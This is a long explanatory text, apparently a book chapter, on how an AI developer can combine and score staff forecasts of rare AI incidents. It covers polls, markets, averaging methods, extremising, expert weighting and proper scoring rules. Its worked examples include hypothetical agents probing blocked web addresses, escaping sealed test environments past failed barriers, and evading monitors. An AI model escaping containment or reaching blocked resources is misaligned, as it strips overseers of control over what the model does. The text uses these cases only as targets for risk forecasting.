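Employees who read the same incident report can make different forecasts. A developer can ask each person for a probability and combine the answers with a formula. The best evidence that such a poll can match a market's accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

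### Polls against markets

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to a market, where they traded with each other, or to a poll, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams and were scored for accuracy. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. The researchers left superforecasters out of the comparison, so they can't explain the polls' advantage, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

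Traders see other people's prices and poll respondents usually don't, so this extra information may explain part of the difference between the two systems. Another experiment in the same tournament removed the information gap by having 535 traders state a probability every time they placed an order on one of 113 questions. The researchers then combined these probabilities in steps. The table shows Brier scores, which measure squared error, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.5.

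| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for good track records | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The gap between the best poll result and the market price could be due to chance. But averaging the two was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, so the traders knew something that the price had missed. Their stated probabilities did better than prices when there was little trading or the answer was months away, which describes most of a developer's questions about AI incidents. Prices did better just before a question closed. About nine-tenths of the poll's improvement came from dropping old forecasts and weighting people by their track records, so a developer should focus on these before the exact formula.

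Choosing forecasters with strong track records also helps a lot. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared small groups of elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season, with groups more than three times as large. On 136 questions, the elite groups scored 0.156 in polls and 0.173 in a market, while the larger groups scored 0.203 and 0.215 (lower is better). The elite groups' error was about 21% lower, but the difference between polls and markets was again small enough to be chance. Even a simple average of the elite forecasts was more accurate than the most refined combination of the larger groups' forecasts.

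A developer can't copy all of this. The top 2% of a staff of 300 is six people, and it takes many settled questions to tell whether they are skilled or lucky. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 82 days, whereas a question about catastrophe may stay open for decades. The participants also had little reason to misstate their beliefs, but employees do have a reason if their forecasts could delay a product. The tournament shows that a developer can combine forecasts well without a market, but it doesn't show that the developer's staff will forecast catastrophes accurately.

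### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

Suppose five people put the probability of a serious incident this year at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The mean is their sum divided by five, or 6%. The median is the middle forecast, 2%. To get the geometric mean of odds, the developer converts each forecast to odds, multiplies them together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

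(1/99 × 1/49 × 1/49 × 1/19 × 1/4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.035, or a probability of about 3.4%

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The three answers differ by a factor of three because the methods treat extreme forecasts differently.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 6% | 2% | 3.4% |
| The lowest forecast falls to 0.001% | 5.8% | 2% | 0.9% |
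| The highest forecast rises to 60% | 14% | 2% | 4.8% |

Neither change affects the median, which is useful if the extreme forecasts are typing errors or attempts to sway the result, but not if an extreme forecast comes from the one person who had seen the alerts. Very low forecasts hardly affect the mean, but they affect the geometric mean so strongly that a single forecast of zero would make the group's forecast zero.

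The mean is the right choice if the panel members hold rival theories and the developer can't tell which one is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If each expert has an even chance of being right, the probability is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. For the five-member panel, if the incident would cost $10 billion and each member is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 6% of that, or $600 million. A developer that used 3.4% would budget for only $340 million.

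The geometric mean of odds is better suited to people who have each weighed all the arguments, including each other's. It also fits well with Bayes' rule, because when everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio of a new report, the developer gets the same result whether it updates the forecasts before or after pooling them. If the five people agree on a likelihood ratio of 3, the result is 9.6% either way. The mean gives 14.2% if the developer updates first and 16.1% if it pools first.

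There is also some evidence for the geometric mean. In a test on 899 settled Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each method's score by more than the differences between the methods. However, few of the questions were about very rare events, where the choice of method matters most.

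A reasonable default is to use the geometric mean for scoring accuracy and the arithmetic mean for decisions about expected harm, and to record the individual forecasts alongside both. When the two means differ as much as they do here, the developer should next find out why one person said 20%.

### Why extremising is dangerous for rare events

All three methods give a result somewhere between the lowest and the highest forecast, which can be wrong when people have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so both forecast a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the combined forecast should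 be 3/4, but an average still gives 2/3.

Extremising corrects for this by moving the combined forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the combined odds to a power *a* greater than 1. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues used powers of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite teams, which they estimated from earlier seasons.

Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 changes the five-person panel's forecast from 3.4% to 0.7%, which is lower than any member's own forecast, even though nobody has offered a reason for optimism. Moving a forecast away from 50% makes sense only if everyone would have started at 50% without evidence, and hardly anyone starts there for a serious incident.

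Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore measure extremising from the base rate. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Each expert's forecast partly reflects the base rate, and an average gives the base rate too much weight compared with the experts' separate evidence. In the panel's case, suppose everyone started from a base rate of 1%. Their combined 3.4% is then an increase, and extremising it by the same power of 1.5 gives 6.2%:

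log-odds of 1% + 1.5 × (log-odds of 3.4% − log-odds of 1%) = log-odds of 6.2%

The same five forecasts and the same power give either 0.7% or 6.2%, depending on the starting point. In the Metaculus test, where 36% of the questions resolved "yes", extremising away from 36% was somewhat more accurate than extremising away from 50%. The analyst knew the 36% only in hindsight, and a developer will be much less sure of the base rate for a catastrophe.

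How far to extremise depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the best method changes gradually from averaging, when everyone has the same information, to strong extremising, when nobody shares any. Forecasts from people who work closely together can be averaged. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information can make it right to move the average back towards the base rate. Employees of one developer read the same reports and talk to each other, so the developer should not extremise their forecasts by default.

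No formula for combining forecasts can recover information that the forecasts don't contain. Suppose agents can escape only if two barriers are both broken, and everyone believes that each barrier has an independent 10% chance of being broken. The network team discovers that its barrier is broken and raises its forecast of an escape route from 1% to 10%. Separately, the team responsible for the other barrier discovers that its own is broken and also forecasts 10%. The true probability is now 100%, but any average of the two forecasts gives 10%, and extremising away from 50% lowers that to 3.6%. Treating the two discoveries as independent evidence about the route would still give only 55%. The teams can get the right answer only by telling each other what they found.

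### Weighting people by their track records

Equal weights are a reasonable start, but the tournament's best results relied on unequal ones. In the larger teams that Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied, the most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the median one. In the five-person panel, giving the person who said 20% three times the weight of each of the others would raise the mean from 6% to 10%. The weights should come from forecasters' scores on settled questions. The next section explains how to calculate these scores.

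A newly assembled panel has no track record. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, creates one with test questions. Whoever runs the panel knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. A developer could take these questions from its own logs, such as how many of 10,000 archived runs contain an attempt to reach a blocked web address. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of being above.

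With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about nine answers inside their ranges, split evenly around the median, and one outside. The model's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose expert A has one answer below the range, four in each half and one above, which gives a score of 0.83. Expert B's ranges are too narrow, so three answers fall below them, two in each half and three above, which gives a score of 0.0018. The model multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's ranges are twice as informative as A's, A gets more than 200 times the weight. The analyst can also drop experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

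These weights can be unstable. If two of B's answers had fallen just inside the ranges instead of just outside, B's calibration score would have been 0.10, 56 times higher. A developer should use more than ten questions if it can, or limit how much the weights can differ.

Specialists have also disputed whether performance weights beat equal weights. Early comparisons tested the performance weights on the same questions used to set them, which gave them an unfair advantage. Later studies that used separate questions for testing have mostly still favoured performance weights, but by less, and people still disagree about how to design such tests. A harder problem for AI risk is that someone who knows the logs well may have no special insight into whether an escape would lead to mass deaths. Test questions are most useful for estimating the early branches of an event tree, because those resemble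 things the developer can check. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the limitations of Bayesian networks, so even a short test is better than assuming that senior people are well calibrated.

### Private estimates first, then discussion

If people's errors are independent, they tend to cancel out in the average. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. A meeting in which the most senior person speaks first can quickly make errors correlated. Suppose the head of the five-person panel opens by saying 1%, and everyone else moves halfway towards that in log-odds. The geometric mean of odds drops from 3.4% to 1.9% without any new evidence. The forecasts are also closer together, so anyone who reads the minutes will overestimate the panel's certainty.

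Forecasters should therefore write down their first estimates and main reasons privately before they see anyone else's. Talking afterward can still help. The poll that beat the market in the tournament was the one in which teammates could share information, and the two teams with broken barriers would not have found the route without talking.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines privacy with discussion. A facilitator collects anonymous estimates and reasons, sends everyone a summary and asks for new estimates, often for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a superior or change one's mind. However, people may move their estimates towards the middle of the group's range merely because it is the middle, and written summaries can omit important details.

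In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), people research the question and each make a private estimate. They then see the anonymous results and discuss them with each other. Afterwards, each person makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. The cybersecurity experts in SaferAI's risk models followed a similar sequence.

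IDEA suits an AI developer better after an incident, because much of the disagreement will come from one team having facts that another lacks. The developer should keep both rounds of estimates and compare their accuracy over many questions to see whether the discussions are helping. If people move their estimates towards the most senior member's and accuracy doesn't improve, the facilitator should hide the names or leave that person out of the discussion.

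### Who should be on the panel?

Adding more employees helps less than it appears to when their errors are correlated. The design effect, which adjusts for repeated runs of one model, applies to them too. With a correlation of 0.5, ten colleagues count as 1.8 independent forecasters, and a hundred count as just under two. Three outsiders with unrelated errors would be more useful than the hundred colleagues if each were as accurate as a colleague.

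Outsiders usually lack access to inside information, though, and it's unclear how much this matters. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which elite forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information. But geopolitical events leave a lot of public evidence, while the warning signs before the July attack were in OpenAI's internal alerts. The 16 people on Metaculus who expected an event of this kind in late 2028 could not see those alerts.

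The people closest to an incident have the opposite problem. They know the most about what happened, but they may also have approved the test environment that failed, and their bonuses may depend on the next release. Their incentives can bias forecasts in either direction. A manager who wants to launch on time has a reason to give a low forecast, while a security engineer who wants more staff, or fears blame for missing the next attack, has a reason to give a high one.

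A developer shouldn't exclude the incident responders, because it would lose its best evidence. They can present the facts to the panel, answer questions and submit their own forecasts as a separate group. The panel should consist of people from other teams and some outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. Managers should see each group's results but not who gave which forecast. Someone without a stake in the release should keep the names so that each person's forecasts can still be scored.

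Comparing the groups can show why they disagree. Suppose the responders' median is 2% and the outsiders' is 8%, and the developer gives the outsiders access to the incident logs. If the outsiders' median drops to 3%, most of the gap came from missing information. If it stays at 8%, the gap comes from judgement or incentives, and averaging the forecasts would hide a disagreement that the board ought to know about. Outsiders have incentives too, since a developer that dislikes their forecasts may not invite them back. A fixed term and payment that doesn't depend on their forecasts would reduce this pressure.

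### Markets inside the company

A developer could also set up a market for its own staff, which would keep confidential information inside the company. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British government analysts have all tried internal markets, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* Results varied, but all the trials were small, and markets become more accurate with more traders. The best-known study of corporate markets, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), found that they often improved on company experts' forecasts, but that Google's market was biased towards optimism. A similar bias in a market on safety would lead the developer to underestimate risks.

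The usual remedy for a lack of traders is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. The most common type, the logarithmic market scoring rule, sets the price of a "yes" contract by the formula

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far, and *b* determines how slowly the price moves. In a randomised comparison with more than 1,300 forecasters, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found that markets of this type were more accurate than ones in which people could trade only with each other, especially when few people were trading.

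The formula works less well for rare events. Suppose a contract pays $1 and *b* is 250, the value in the tournament. An employee can raise the price of a "yes" contract from 2 cents to 4 cents by buying 178 of them for about $5. A colleague who thinks the original price was right has to spend about $173 on 178 "no" contracts to push it back, and makes a profit of about $5 if no incident happens. Few people would tie up $173 for a year to make $5, so a small bet could leave the price too high for a long time.

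Employees who can see a market price also learn what their colleagues think before they have formed their own view, and a contract on an incident would pay some employees if the incident happened. An internal market is therefore better suited to questions that settle quickly and that many employees know something about, such as whether a new monitor will be ready by March. Traders' earnings could help identify good forecasters for the panel. In the tournament, people who had qualified as elite through a market did about as well in later polls as those who had qualified through polls.

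### AI forecasters and simulated experts

AI forecasters cost little to run, are available at any hour and can read far more than a person can. A developer can also run one inside its own network and give it confidential logs. But in all four quarterly comparisons on Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems, though one of the four gaps was small enough to be chance. The professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. If the trend continues in a straight line, these systems would catch up around June 2027, but newer models may already have narrowed the gap.

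ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, also compares AI systems with superforecasters. In a survey the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains why many of them thought this would mean little. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, which favours machines. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. These objections are sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making them because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

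About half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, so an AI system can score well on them by finding the current price and repeating it. It couldn't do that for most of a developer's questions about AI risk, because no liquid market covers them. The developer should therefore judge an AI forecaster only by questions that had no public price or crowd forecast when it answered.

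Tests on past events can also mislead, because the model may have seen the outcome in its training data or may find it in a search. The methods of successful AI forecasters may not work for catastrophes. More than a third of the prize-winning entries in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 kept their forecasts between a minimum and a maximum, which prevents disastrous scores when the forecaster misunderstands a question. A minimum of 1% does little harm on an ordinary question, but it would overstate a 0.01% risk a hundredfold.

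Language models sometimes stand in for human experts, as in SaferAI's cyberattack models. Ten simulated experts based on the same model may have different names and job descriptions, but they share its training and most of its errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ten provide about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasters. A developer that pooled them equally with five people would give two-thirds of the weight to what is nearly a single opinion. It should first combine the ten into one forecast, then weight that forecast by its track record, as it would a person's.

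## How can forecasts be scored when the worst outcomes are so rare?

A developer that wants to give its better forecasters more weight can identify them by scoring each forecast once the outcome is known, but a badly chosen scoring rule encourages people to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an incident counts as 1 and no incident as 0. An employee who believes an incident has a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for saying 20%, but only 0.2 for saying 0%. Employees who want a good score will therefore report a 0% chance for any incident they think is unlikely.

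### Two proper scores

The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the gap:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Some studies also add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which is why always answering 50% scores 0.5 in some comparisons and 0.25 in others.) A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

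q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The stated forecast affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. The employee in the example now expects a score of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%, so the employee does better by being honest.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A 20% forecast scores −ln 0.2, or 1.6, if the incident happens and −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if it doesn't. The unit is called a nat. The expected cost of stating p instead of q is

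q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. This score is closely related to Bayes' rule. If one forecaster's total is 3 nats lower than another's, the outcomes were e³, or about 20, times as probable under the first person's forecasts.

Making people compete can spoil their incentive to forecast honestly, even when the scoring formula is sensible. Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasting models with a "parimutuel gambling score", under which the models bet against each other and share the stakes. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this score is improper with three or more competitors. It can also mislead when researchers compare each model with a fixed reference. If the true probability is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a model that forecasts zero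 has a higher expected reward than one that forecasts 0.1%. A prize for the best forecaster of the year similarly tempts people to gamble. The developer should base each person's score, and any bonus, only on that person's forecasts and the outcomes.

### Calibration, resolution and base uncertainty

A developer can learn more from an average Brier score by splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

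Suppose its staff made 1,000 forecasts of whether a batch of test runs would contain an attempt to reach a blocked web address.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Batches with an attempt | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 40% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of the event. Here b is 14%, so base uncertainty is 0.1204, and the forecasters can't change it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, which is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.004. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate riskier batches from safer ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall 14%, which is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064. The Brier score is base uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution, or 0.1204 + 0.004 − 0.0064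 = 0.118.

Someone who said 14% every time would have scored 0.1204. The staff knew something about which batches were risky, but they lost more than half the benefit of that knowledge because their 5% forecasts were too low and their 40% forecasts were too high. The developer can correct this kind of error by telling them about it. Improving resolution is harder because it requires better information.

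This split also shows why a good score can be worthless for rare events. If an event happens 2% of the time, a person who always forecasts zero has a Brier score of 0.02. That is much better than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%, but it takes no skill. A developer should compare people only on the same questions, and always include a simple baseline such as the base rate.

### Scoring a forecast of incident counts

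A forecast of how many incidents will happen next quarter should give a probability for each possible number. The developer can apply the logarithmic score to the probability given to the number that occurs, or use the ranked probability score, which turns the count into a series of yes-or-no questions (will there be no incidents, at most one, at most two, and so on) and adds up their Brier scores. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the version for continuous quantities, which integrates the Brier score over every possible threshold.

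Suppose three people forecast a quarter in which two incidents then occur:

| Forecaster | None | One | Two | Three | Logarithmic score | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| C | 5% | 50% | 15% | 30% | 1.9 | 0.40 |

A's ranked score is 0.5² + 0.8² + 0.05², because A gave 50% to "none", which was wrong, 80% to "at most one", also wrong, and 95% to "at most two", which was right. A and C have the same logarithmic score because both gave 15% to two incidents, the actual number. C has a much better ranked score because C put most of the remaining probability on one or three incidents, while A put 50% on none.

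The developer should keep errors about risk separate from errors about workload. If staff forecast the number of incidents for 50,000 runs and the company then does 100,000, a good estimate of the incident rate will get a bad score. Forecasters can instead give a probability distribution for the rate, and the developer can convert it into a distribution for the number of incidents once it knows how many runs took place.

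Another option is to forecast the time until the next incident. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) covers cases where the observation period may end before the event happens. If a quarter passes without an incident, the developer can apply the logarithmic score to the probability that the forecaster gave to a wait longer than a quarter. Leaving out quarters without incidents would favour forecasters who expected an incident soon.

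### How many questions would it take?

Suppose the true probability of some kind of incident is 2%, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%. The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of two, but this worsens their expected score per question by only 0.01², or 0.0001, under the Brier score and about 0.004 nats under the logarithmic score. For the evidence to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1, the total gap in logarithmic score must reach ln 20, or about 3 nats, which takes about 765 independent questions on average.

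| True probability | Rival forecast | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost | Questions needed for 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 29 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.044 | 67 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0039 | 765 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.00039 | 7,700 |

Across the 765 questions, there would be about 15 incidents if the true probability were 2% and about eight if it were 1%. Luck would still put the worse forecaster ahead about one time in six, on either score. A developer that asked 40 such questions a quarter would need almost five years to get through them. It would need even longer to reach those odds, because questions about AI incidents are seldom independent. A single flaw in a test environment could settle a dozen of them at once.

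Larger errors are also difficult to detect. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 forecasts in which one model always assigns a probability of 0.1% and another assigns a third of that. They favour a model only if a confidence interval for the score difference excludes zero. More than 12 events would favour the 0.1% model, fewer than two would favour the other, and anything in between would be inconclusive. If the true probability were 0.1%, more than 12 events would occur only about 21% of the time.

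### How the two scores treat a confident miss

Suppose two people put the chance of a serious incident at 1% and 0.01%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes these forecasts even after the incident has happened, because it measures absolute gaps and all three are close to zero. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true risk is 0.1%, someone who calls the incident impossible will have a better expected score than someone who says 0.3%. But a developer that believed the first person might skip safeguards entirely,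 while believing the second would only make it somewhat too careful.

The logarithmic score measures relative gaps, so it penalizes the first person far more. Serafini and colleagues suggest that it may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. However, one confident miss can dominate a forecaster's whole record. A miss at 0.01% adds the same penalty as about 180 questions where the forecast was 5% and the event didn't happen. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) mentions critics who object to the heavy penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. Their objection is reasonable if the forecaster misread the question or typed the wrong number. A developer could treat any forecast below one in a million as one in a million, which limits the penalty to 13.8 nats and hardly affects anyone who takes the questions seriously. With that limit,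 the logarithmic score is the better choice for small probabilities.

### Scoring only after a disaster

Lerch and colleagues show that looking for whoever predicted a disaster, as people naturally do after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, rewards people who always predict calamity. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, they compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything that could be known in advance, with an "extremist" whose forecasts were deliberately much too high. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. But on the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

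A company that scores forecasts only when an incident happens can end up favoring employees who overstate the risk. Suppose one employee puts the chance of an incident at 50% every quarter and another puts it at 5%, and one incident happens in 20 quarters. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, the first employee scores 0.7 nats in the quarter with the incident and the second scores 3.0, so the first looks much better. Over all 20 quarters, the second is clearly better, with a total of 4.0 nats to the first's 13.9.

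Judging forecasters by one disaster can have serious consequences for them. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. In the days before the earthquake, the estimated chance of one of magnitude 5.5 or more near the town was around one in 1,000, and the earthquake alone could not show whether that estimate was wrong.

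A developer can emphasise severe outcomes without selecting cases afterwards by using weighted scores that stay proper, which Lerch and colleagues discuss. In the ranked score above, for example, it could decide in advance to count the question "at most three incidents?" five times as much as "none?". Each part is a proper score, so the weighted sum is too. The weights make the score more relevant, but the developer still has just as few severe events to learn from.

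### Precursors and short-term questions

Instead of scoring forecasts of catastrophes, a developer can most simply score forecasts of more frequent events that could lead to one. An event tree lists candidates. The developer could ask how many agents will try to reach a blocked address next month, whether a monitor will catch at least 90% of planted cases, or whether an outside tester will escape from a sealed environment within a week. When the probabilities are around 20%, it takes about 67 questions to detect a forecaster who gives half the correct probability.

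AI developers also have an advantage over earthquake researchers, because they can run the same model a million times. Suppose one employee predicts that a model will give a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, and another predicts once in 100,000. A million samples would produce about 100 harmful answers if the first is right and about ten if the second is. This is an easy way to find out who can tell small probabilities apart, at least for events that a developer can reproduce.

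Neither kind of question tests forecasts for the last branches of the tree, and neither do the test questions used to weight experts. Employees can also influence many of the short-term outcomes, so an engineer should not be scored on forecasts about her own project.

### Does skill on common questions carry over?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence on this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. The questions ranged from the next few years to the end of the century, and 38 of the 172 had known answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and competitions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting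 tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

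Multiplying each column gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts. That exaggerates the evidence, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. A forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong about everything in the table, so the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. In these examples the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. A developer that chose its panel by average accuracy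 would have missed this difference between subjects, so it should also keep scores by subject.

Simple rules also did well. Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that nothing would change or a rule that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Any developer that runs a panel should score both rules alongside the panel's forecasts.

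People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Skill on short-term questions may still carry over to rare events, but nobody can yet score the long-term forecasts. So the developer can't settle an argument between a colleague who says 0.1% and one who says 10% by checking who had the better record on short-term questions. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but most forecasts of catastrophe before then were very low, so those questions may not help much in identifying the better forecasters.

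### Conditional forecasts

A developer can score a conditional forecast if the condition occurs and cancel it if not. For example, it might ask, "If an agent gets out of a sealed test this year, will staff stop it within an hour?" Forecasters still do best by saying what they believe, since a cancelled question doesn't affect their scores. But the developer gets less data. If it asks 50 such questions and each condition has a 20% chance of occurring, it can expect to score ten. The conditions that interest it most, such as an agent taking over a power grid, will probably never occur, so forecasts that depend on them will remain untested. The outcome also has to be known soon after the condition occurs. "If an agent escapes, will there be a catastrophe by 2050?" remains unsettled for decades even if the agent escapes tomorrow.

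Comparing two conditional forecasts doesn't show what a safeguard achieves. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of forecasts of COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments would be more likely to impose one in a bad epidemic. Similarly, someone might forecast more incidents if a developer doubles its monitoring, because a developer would probably do that only after something alarming happened.

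Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if someone introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the right question for a decision, but the answer usually can't be observed. If a developer can assign the policy at random, for example by applying a new monitor to a random half of its test batches, it can score forecasts for both halves and measure the effect directly. It can't do this for a rule that applies to the whole company.

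### Reciprocal scoring

For questions that nobody will be able to settle, Karger and colleagues suggest scoring people on how well they predict other skilled forecasters. The organiser recruits people with strong track records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and their prize shrinks with the square of their error. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

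This depends on what people expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any effort, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on any of these answers, none gains by changing it alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious work, and that such work leads to the same answer, 500 million is the only stable outcome.

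In June 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a broader measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group was slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). So reciprocal scoring motivated people almost as well as scoring for accuracy. But these were ordinary questions with answers less than a month away, and the results come from a preprint without peer review.

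Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that both groups share. If two groups of superforecasters had each given the mathematics result a 2.3% chance in 2022, both would have earned nearly perfect reciprocal scores. A developer can therefore use the method to encourage effort, but not as evidence that a 0.1% forecast of catastrophe is right.

The method also discourages forecasters from using private information, which is a serious weakness for AI developers. Someone who has seen an alarming log will score better by ignoring it if the other group hasn't seen it, because the aim is to match the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% in a group of 50 and 59% in a group of five. A developer with small panels should therefore give both groups the same logs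 before they begin. The organiser should also keep the membership secret, because members of the two groups could collude, which is easier among colleagues than among strangers.

### What exactly was the question?

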